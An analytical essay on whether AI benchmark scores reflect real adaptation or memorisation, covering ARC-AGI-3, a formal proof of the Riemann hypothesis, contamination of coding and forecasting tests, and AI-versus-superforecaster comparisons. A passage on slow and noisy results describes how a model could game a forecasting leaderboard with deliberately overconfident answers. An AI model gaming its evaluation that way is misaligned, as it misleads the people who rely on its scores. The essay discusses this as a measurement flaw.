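If critics take a low score to show that a model can't adapt, and a high score to show only that it has practised, no result can count in the model's favour. They can avoid this by saying in advance what result would change their minds. The ARC Prize Foundation did this for ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games on which leading models scored below 1% at launch. A system beats the test if it needs no more moves than people do on private games it has never seen. The private games are also deliberately different from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help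 less.

Chollet also gave a broader criterion, writing in 2024 that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single fixed test could show that, because people would have to keep looking for such tasks and failing to find any.

### From the test to the system

Many critics go on to claim that AI systems don't learn, which the argument doesn't support. Riemer and Peter begin with the idea that for AI, an exam measures only performance on the exam. A few paragraphs later they write that language models "don't really learn", but a test that can't show whether a system learns can't establish this.

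Bayes' theorem makes the point precisely. The odds that a model can adapt, after someone has seen its score, are

odds before × *P*(score if it can adapt) / *P*(score if it can't)

If a model is equally likely to get 55% on Humanity's Last Exam whether or not it can adapt, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. In practice the fraction is probably a little above 1, because a model that reasons well about new problems should also do better on hard exam questions. A high score would then be weak evidence for adaptation, and it is hard to see how it could be evidence against it.

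Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made both kinds of claim. Riemer and Peter cite him for the view that no static test captures what is essential about humanity, which he says is people's ability to keep evolving and to take on questions nobody had imagined. In 2023, Olmo, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and others made a more specific criticism of tests of planning. Many of these tests used everyday tasks, so even if a model planned very well, it was hard to tell whether it was planning or retrieving what it knew about such tasks.

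Kambhampati also argued in Communications of the ACM that nothing about how language models are trained or used suggests that they can do principled reasoning. That claim needs evidence about the models themselves. It was easier to defend when developers mainly trained models to predict text. Developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers and rewarded successful reasoning, and by 2025 the leading models had made substantial progress on difficult planning problems.

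Low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1 shows that it couldn't solve most of those puzzles in that format. It may have learned poorly, but it may also have had trouble seeing shapes in rows of digits, whereas people see the puzzles as coloured squares.

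## How have AI systems done where remembered answers cannot help?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing very well on tasks whose answers they could not have remembered. In March, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people. In November, Anthropic's Claude and one of the company's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

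### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how a system explores without being given examples, which the earlier ARC puzzles did not test. Each of the 135 games uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

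Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the goal is to copy a target in the top-left corner. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test models through their companies' servers, and keeps another 55 for its annual contest, where systems run without an internet connection.

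To avoid near-copies, the Foundation tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. Suppose each game alone needs a 100-line program. The games would count as too similar if a single program of 100 lines or fewer solved both. If their solutions had 80 lines in common, a joint program would need 120 lines, and the games would pass. The check therefore catches near-copies, but it can't show that every game requires something new.

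The Foundation also had programs play at random, and aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries. It allowed a higher rate for tutorials, and random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

### How people did

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and only one attempt at each game. The Foundation paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. It kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished every level.

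As with ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. Across all the candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes, although players had at least 20. Many people probably gave up, so a more determined group might have done better.

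### How the scoring works

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

If people need ten actions, a system that also takes ten gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to system actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. Only actions in the game count, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning between them without lowering its score.

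To save money, the Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. In practice, it would stop the slowest system in this example after 50 actions and give it no credit. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for a single level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a system that learns slowly on level 2 also never gets to try the later levels.

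Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/21, or 29%. The total score is the average over all games.

### The dispute over the human baseline

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that people and models were therefore scored on different scales. The human score of 100% meant that somebody could finish each game, while a model's score compared it with a very good player and squared the result, which made any shortfall larger.

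In April 2026, the Foundation began comparing systems with the median player on each level instead of the second-best. One reason was that luck could affect a player's result. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing. If the second-best player on a level took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a system that took 40 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

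The Foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100% overall. It says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

Even the new baseline is higher than an average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck on the level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average tester scored roughly 48% on the public games.

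### From below 1% to 30%

In the Foundation's first list of scores under the new rules, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize used AI tools to study 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and checked the findings by hand. The models usually identified what a key did but failed to turn this into a rule they could plan with.

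Remembered games sometimes made the models perform worse. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as Breakout, and models wasted moves testing rules from familiar games. In another game, Opus 4.7 mistakenly treated clicking as a way to teleport its character. This was enough to win the simple first level, but the next level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered.

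Scores rose sharply in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### How much of the failure was forgetting?

Five days after Opus 5's result, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's standard scaffold had lowered Sol's score. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves.

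OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. Sol kept its reasoning, and when it ran out of space it summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. (This isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the semi-private games are harder.)

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted these settings as fair because every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He still objected to scaffolds designed for the benchmark. Such scaffolds can produce very uneven results. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one public game and 0% on another.

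OpenAI's experiment casts doubt on what ARC Prize concluded from the earlier replays. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may well win a level without learning the game, even if it could have learned it with a normal memory. But forgetting can't explain the whole gap between Sol and the average human tester, since Sol still scored lower when it kept its reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

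When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games. It scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping and summarising reasoning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard scaffold with 81.2%.

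| Model | Standard scaffold | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write down for later, so the scaffold tests note-taking as well as learning. It is a reasonable way to compare companies' models, and the leading models still get different scores on it. The adapter is the better test of adaptation, because learning a game depends on remembering what you have worked out, and the human players could remember their own thoughts.

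TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right in its main criticism, that the 99.9% belongs to a whole system, but its headline goes too far. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games with much the same settings, so most of Astra's improvement over Sol must have come from the model.

TNW is right about another comparison, which it had also published itself. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% and 7.8% in its results table and states in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's settings. Copying the table as plain text joins the footnote's number to Sol's score, which then reads 17.8%.

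TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse companies of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until their scores improve. OpenAI published the best of six reasoning settings, but the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6% with the adapter, so choosing the best setting added about three points at most. The choice of scaffold added 37 points.

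At its highest reasoning setting, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

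### What Astra's notes show

ARC Prize published some of the notes that Astra wrote while playing. One game has coloured mechanisms that rotate and change length. Astra's plan for it reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another note, Astra listed the grid points it had to click to operate each mechanism.

Astra connected actions with their effects and then used those connections to plan several moves ahead, the step that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept missing. It also invented the shorthand during the game. However, these notes come from public games, which Astra could have encountered in training, so its score on the semi-private games is better evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules.

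In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened. The people had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat this as a fair comparison.

### Could the models have practised on similar games?

In its April paper, the ARC Prize Foundation warned that developers could generate large numbers of similar games and train models on them. It wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data. OpenAI says in a footnote that the adapter's settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but the footnote doesn't cover Astra's training.

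Scores on the public games are almost useless for answering this question, because a program released by the Foundation gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system at 100%, but both perfect scores come from public games.

Like the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the semi-private games could leak through the companies' servers. The contest avoids this by running entries offline on the fully private games, which the Foundation gives to very few partners. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and because access to the games is so restricted, leaks are unlikely to explain that score.

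The contest can't rule out that a system has practised on similar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It tries a few actions at a time, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files for later use. Its network doesn't change during the games, so it can keep what it learns about them only in those files or its current context. But one of Frieder's selected entries also used a network that he had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. A system can therefore benefit from earlier training and still learn during the test.

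Some evidence suggests that practice on the public games would help only a little. ARC Prize (2026) gave mid-contest prizes to three teams after the first round ended on 30 June. One of the winners found that results on public games did not reliably predict a system's contest score. Tufa Labs, which also led at that point, reported that hand-made tools had made its model worse.

Practice on lookalike games could have taught Astra some of the mechanics it later met, which would inflate its score. Or it could have taught Astra a good general way to explore. That would be a useful skill, though by Chollet's measure Astra would deserve less credit for efficient learning because it had needed more experience.

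### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games are much simpler than the real world. They have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. An agent that runs a business has to deal with goals that nobody has fully defined and people who change their minds.

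ARC Prize had also said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Chollet argued then that a true AGI would eventually solve the games, because ordinary people can. If he is right, a system that can't solve them isn't an AGI, but a system that can might not be one either.

Still, after this result, the gap between people and AI on these games can no longer support the claim that AGI has not arrived. ARC Prize made that claim in April, when it released its data on human players and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

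### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers another way to rule out remembered answers, because nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous example. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that, apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x* × ln *x*.

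On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

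This is much stronger evidence of reasoning than an exam score. Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, so a persuasive but mistaken argument fails. The check doesn't rely on an answer key, which could contain errors, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis. Claude had learned a lot of mathematics from its training data, but that data contained no proof of the hypothesis.

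Claude proposed the steps of the proof and Lean checked them. Lean can't choose a promising approach or suggest what to prove next, and blind guessing would have had no realistic chance of producing a proof this long. It is therefore very hard to maintain that language models can only retrieve what they have seen.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't show that Claude could have proved it alone, because Alpöge guided the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also didn't choose the question, which Bernhard Riemann had posed 167 years earlier.

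Other results show that this was not just luck. For more than a decade, the best result was a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240, and Astra then helped to prove a limit of 186, according to OpenAI.

The proofs are weaker evidence about how well a model adapts, because the rules of logic stay the same and the model can draw on everything it knows about mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of what Sol could do.

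### What a proof leaves out

A famous proof by an AI model doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because people rarely hear how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. A model with a reliable checker can also fail on most attempts and still solve a problem. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 500 attempts would produce at least one success 99.3% of the time, and the checker would identify it.

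Most everyday work has no such checker. If an agent files a customer's form incorrectly, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and the agent can't try 500 versions and keep the best. Its usefulness for this kind of work depends on how often its first attempt is right.

Astra's scores on other tests also differed widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The AutomationBench score was still the highest of the five models with results on that test, and the two tests may not be equally hard for people. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, while their scores on Artificial Analysis's broad index of benchmarks were nearly the same, at 60.9 and 61.2.

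## Do questions newer than the model remove the problem?

New questions stop a model from answering from memory if nobody had published the answers when its training ended. Some benchmarks use recently published problems, and others ask about events that haven't happened yet. By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as skilled human forecasters. But scores from different months are hard to compare, and the model can still have practised the same kind of question many times.

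### Replacing old problems with new ones

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests on sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder, and records when each one appeared. Testers can then limit a model's test to problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveBench does much the same in other subjects, with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Both can score replies immediately because each problem has a known solution. But each batch stays new only until developers train the next models on data that includes it.

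The 2024 LiveCodeBench paper reported that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on older ones, which suggested that the model had trained on older problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar comparison with ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark based on known software vulnerabilities. Its models' training data might have included these vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built another version using ones from the previous three months.

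| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

These drops don't show how much the models had memorised, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and scoring. The new version has only 20 vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. OpenAI also attributes Sol's 5.5% to a 300-turn limit, and reports 11.5% for Sol with fewer limits. Astra beat Sol on both versions, but its perfect score on the old one was a poor predictor of its score on the new one.

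### How tests on past events leak

Forecasting offers an endless supply of new questions, but the answers take time to arrive. Many researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model to predict past events as if they had not yet happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information gets into these tests.

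Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researchers could already know the answer only if it was no. A model that realised it was being tested on past questions with known answers could infer that she had died, without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way.

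A model's official cutoff doesn't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later, either. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that it was trained on later data, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit, and the date could have been a guess.

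Web search is a bigger problem. Researchers usually set a date filter so that the model finds only old pages, but many old pages have new content. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article whose sidebar listed a story about a launch in December 2023. The percentages for both search engines are approximate because a language model judged which pages revealed the answer, and its ratings matched people's for 76% of a sample.

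Removing the leaky pages wouldn't fully solve this, because search engines rank old pages using newer information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Brier score

Most forecasting benchmarks ask for a probability and score it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

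Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting their uncertainty honestly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both consider the event more likely than not, so they would be right equally often. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is better than Bob's 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

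El Lahib and colleagues measured how much leaks help using the Brier score, where lower is better. They gave an OpenAI model 93 questions about 2025, after its training cutoff. It scored 0.244 with no search results and 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, it scored 0.108. Leaks would probably help less in an ordinary backtest, because every question here had a page that revealed the answer and the model received only the leaky pages.

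Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that if memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, the Brier score falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). For example, if a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 30% chance, and the event happens, its score would be 0.49. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12, and the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer.

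### Does a drop after the cutoff prove memorisation?

Testers often look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, as LiveCodeBench's developers did. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable for forecasts. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier of these questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model knowing most about the world near its cutoff, after which its knowledge goes out of date.

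This weakens the case against the DeepSeek model only a little, because the rules of programming change much more slowly than the news. A change in the contest problems' difficulty would be a more serious alternative explanation.

Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden change exactly at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes should stop all at once, while knowledge should go out of date gradually. Testers can also compare the model with one that has a different cutoff. With these methods, the researchers found a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one model and no significant leakage in five others that the usual check would have flagged. Backtests can therefore still be useful, but a simple comparison of old and new questions isn't enough to show that they are free of leakage.

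### Asking about the future

Four benchmarks avoid the leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Several take questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Time of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Prediction markets and forecasting sites, plus templates filled in from databases | As events resolve, with a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days |
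| FutureBench | News articles, from which an AI agent writes questions, and the market Polymarket | After about a week for news questions, sometimes months for market ones |
| FutureX | 195 websites on politics, sport, technology and other subjects | After the events in each weekly round |
| Prophet Arena | Prediction markets, with 20 new events a day | After each event, ignoring forecasts from the last three hours |

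Together AI's *Back to The Future* (2025) describes the first results from FutureBench. As expected, agents with web search did better than models without it. One question was whether American inflation for June 2025 would reach 2.6%. Claude 3.7 made 11 searches, found that monthly price rises were slowing and answered no. DeepSeek-V3 made three searches, gave more weight to tariffs and answered yes. Inflation was 2.7%, so DeepSeek-V3 was right despite doing less research.

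Yang and colleagues scored 23 models on Prophet Arena, using 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, practically the same as the market's 0.187. But the models could see the market prices when forecasting. In a smaller experiment, models that saw only the prices did nearly as well on average as those that also had news. Matching the market was therefore weak evidence of independent skill. Betting a dollar on each of GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per bet.

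Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced *FutureX* to test agents that can search the web. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), FutureX's questions have four levels of difficulty, and the two hardest make up 70% of the overall score. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, report results for the two easier levels from September 2026. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model, led with 84.7% on single-choice questions, where random guessing would have earned 39%, and 75.1% on questions with several correct answers, where it would have earned 20%.

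Chai and colleagues also trained a small model for forecasting. On 229 ForecastBench questions, its Brier score was 0.151, better than GPT-5.5's 0.184. Part of its advantage came from a scaffold that lets the agent replace old search results with a summary of its current beliefs. On a separate set of Polymarket questions, the scaffold alone improved the untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193, and training improved it to 0.147. The human reference forecast scored better than the trained model, at 0.134.

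### How AI compares with skilled forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In late 2025 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend and expected AI to draw level in November 2026. But in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, had also become the first to rank above them on market questions.

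This comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newest systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. In simplified terms, if the same forecasters score 0.05 worse on one set of questions than on another, the institute treats the first set as 0.05 harder. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

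Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human forecasts are old. Good Judgment is a superforecasting company, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still above them in April.

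Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who points out that with enough entries, one will pass by chance. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above the superforecasters by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. The real systems answer many of the same questions, so their luck isn't independent and the true chance would be lower.

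Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 round, they had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots using their results on other questions, then combined their forecasts into a team forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the team's score depends on the probability that each side gave to the actual outcome:

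score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots gave a probability of 70% and the Pros 80% to an event that happened, the bots would score −13.4. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
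| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better than the bots. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The Pros still have an advantage as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

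*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, though the Metaculus results are better evidence that it equals them than that it beats them.

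### Slow and noisy results

A forecasting benchmark can't score a model until the events happen. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that developers may have to wait days or weeks to find out whether a change to a system helped. Replaying past events with saved copies of old web pages is faster, but an agent then can't search the live web freely.

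The outcomes also depend a lot on luck. On 126 Polymarket questions, Chai and colleagues' model scored 0.147 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.153. Suppose the first had given one event an 80% chance and the second had given it 50%. The first model would score 0.04 on that question if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, while the second would score 0.25 either way. That one outcome would therefore change the gap between their averages by 0.60/126, or about 0.005, which is most of the 0.006 gap.

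A model could even exploit this luck. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark with many questions that depend on one close election. A careful forecaster would say 50% for most of them and score about 0.25. A model that picked a winner and answered everything with near certainty would score worse on average, about 0.50, but half the time it would score close to zero and probably top the leaderboard.

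A correct forecast doesn't show that the reasoning was good, either. Chai and colleagues studied 150 attempts by AI agents to answer 30 Polymarket questions. Agents that made identifiable mistakes, such as overstating their evidence, predicted the right outcome about as often as the others. Thirty questions are too few to show that such mistakes are harmless, but the result illustrates why testers can't judge an agent's reasoning from a handful of outcomes.

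Comparing scores from different periods is even harder because the questions change, whereas a fixed test can at least give old and new models the same ones. The bots' score against the Pros fell from −8.9 in late 2024 to −20.0 in spring 2025, even though newer models had come out in between. The drop may have been chance, since the margins of error overlap, or the later questions may have suited people better.

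### New questions of a familiar kind

Questions about future events can still be routine. ForecastBench generates some of its questions by filling fixed templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics and other records, so a developer can practise on years of past data in the same form. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, considers market questions a better test of judgment in some ways because they are more often about unusual, one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the database questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. LiveCodeBench has a similar limit because a new contest problem may need only a standard technique. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, neither test is designed to make a model learn unfamiliar rules.

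Alexander argues that researchers now need to find out how far AI's success extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how an election victory for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are much harder to score, because if that party loses, nobody can see what would have happened if it had won.

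## Do scores on fixed tests predict performance elsewhere?

Scores on fixed tests often predict performance elsewhere, at least roughly, and this is the best defence of static benchmarks. A flawed benchmark is still useful if the models that score highest on it also do best on other tasks. Scores on one fixed test predict scores on others fairly well, especially when the models differ widely in ability, but they are a much weaker guide to how much work a model will save.

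### Rebuilding ImageNet

Before language models, one of the most important benchmarks in AI was ImageNet, in which a program identifies the object in a photograph. Researchers had competed on the same public images for almost ten years, so they might have tuned their programs to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test in the same way as the old one. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to check the labels, and selected 10,000 images.

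Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the programs barely changed. AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and ranked 64th on both tests. A simple formula described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that scored 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one, and a program that scored 70% would score 57.5%, so a ten-point lead became an 11-point lead. The newest programs lost slightly less than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

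The order was less stable among programs with similar scores. On the old test, the first-placed program was only 0.4 points ahead of the fourth. On the new test, the program that had been fourth came first, and the old leader came third.

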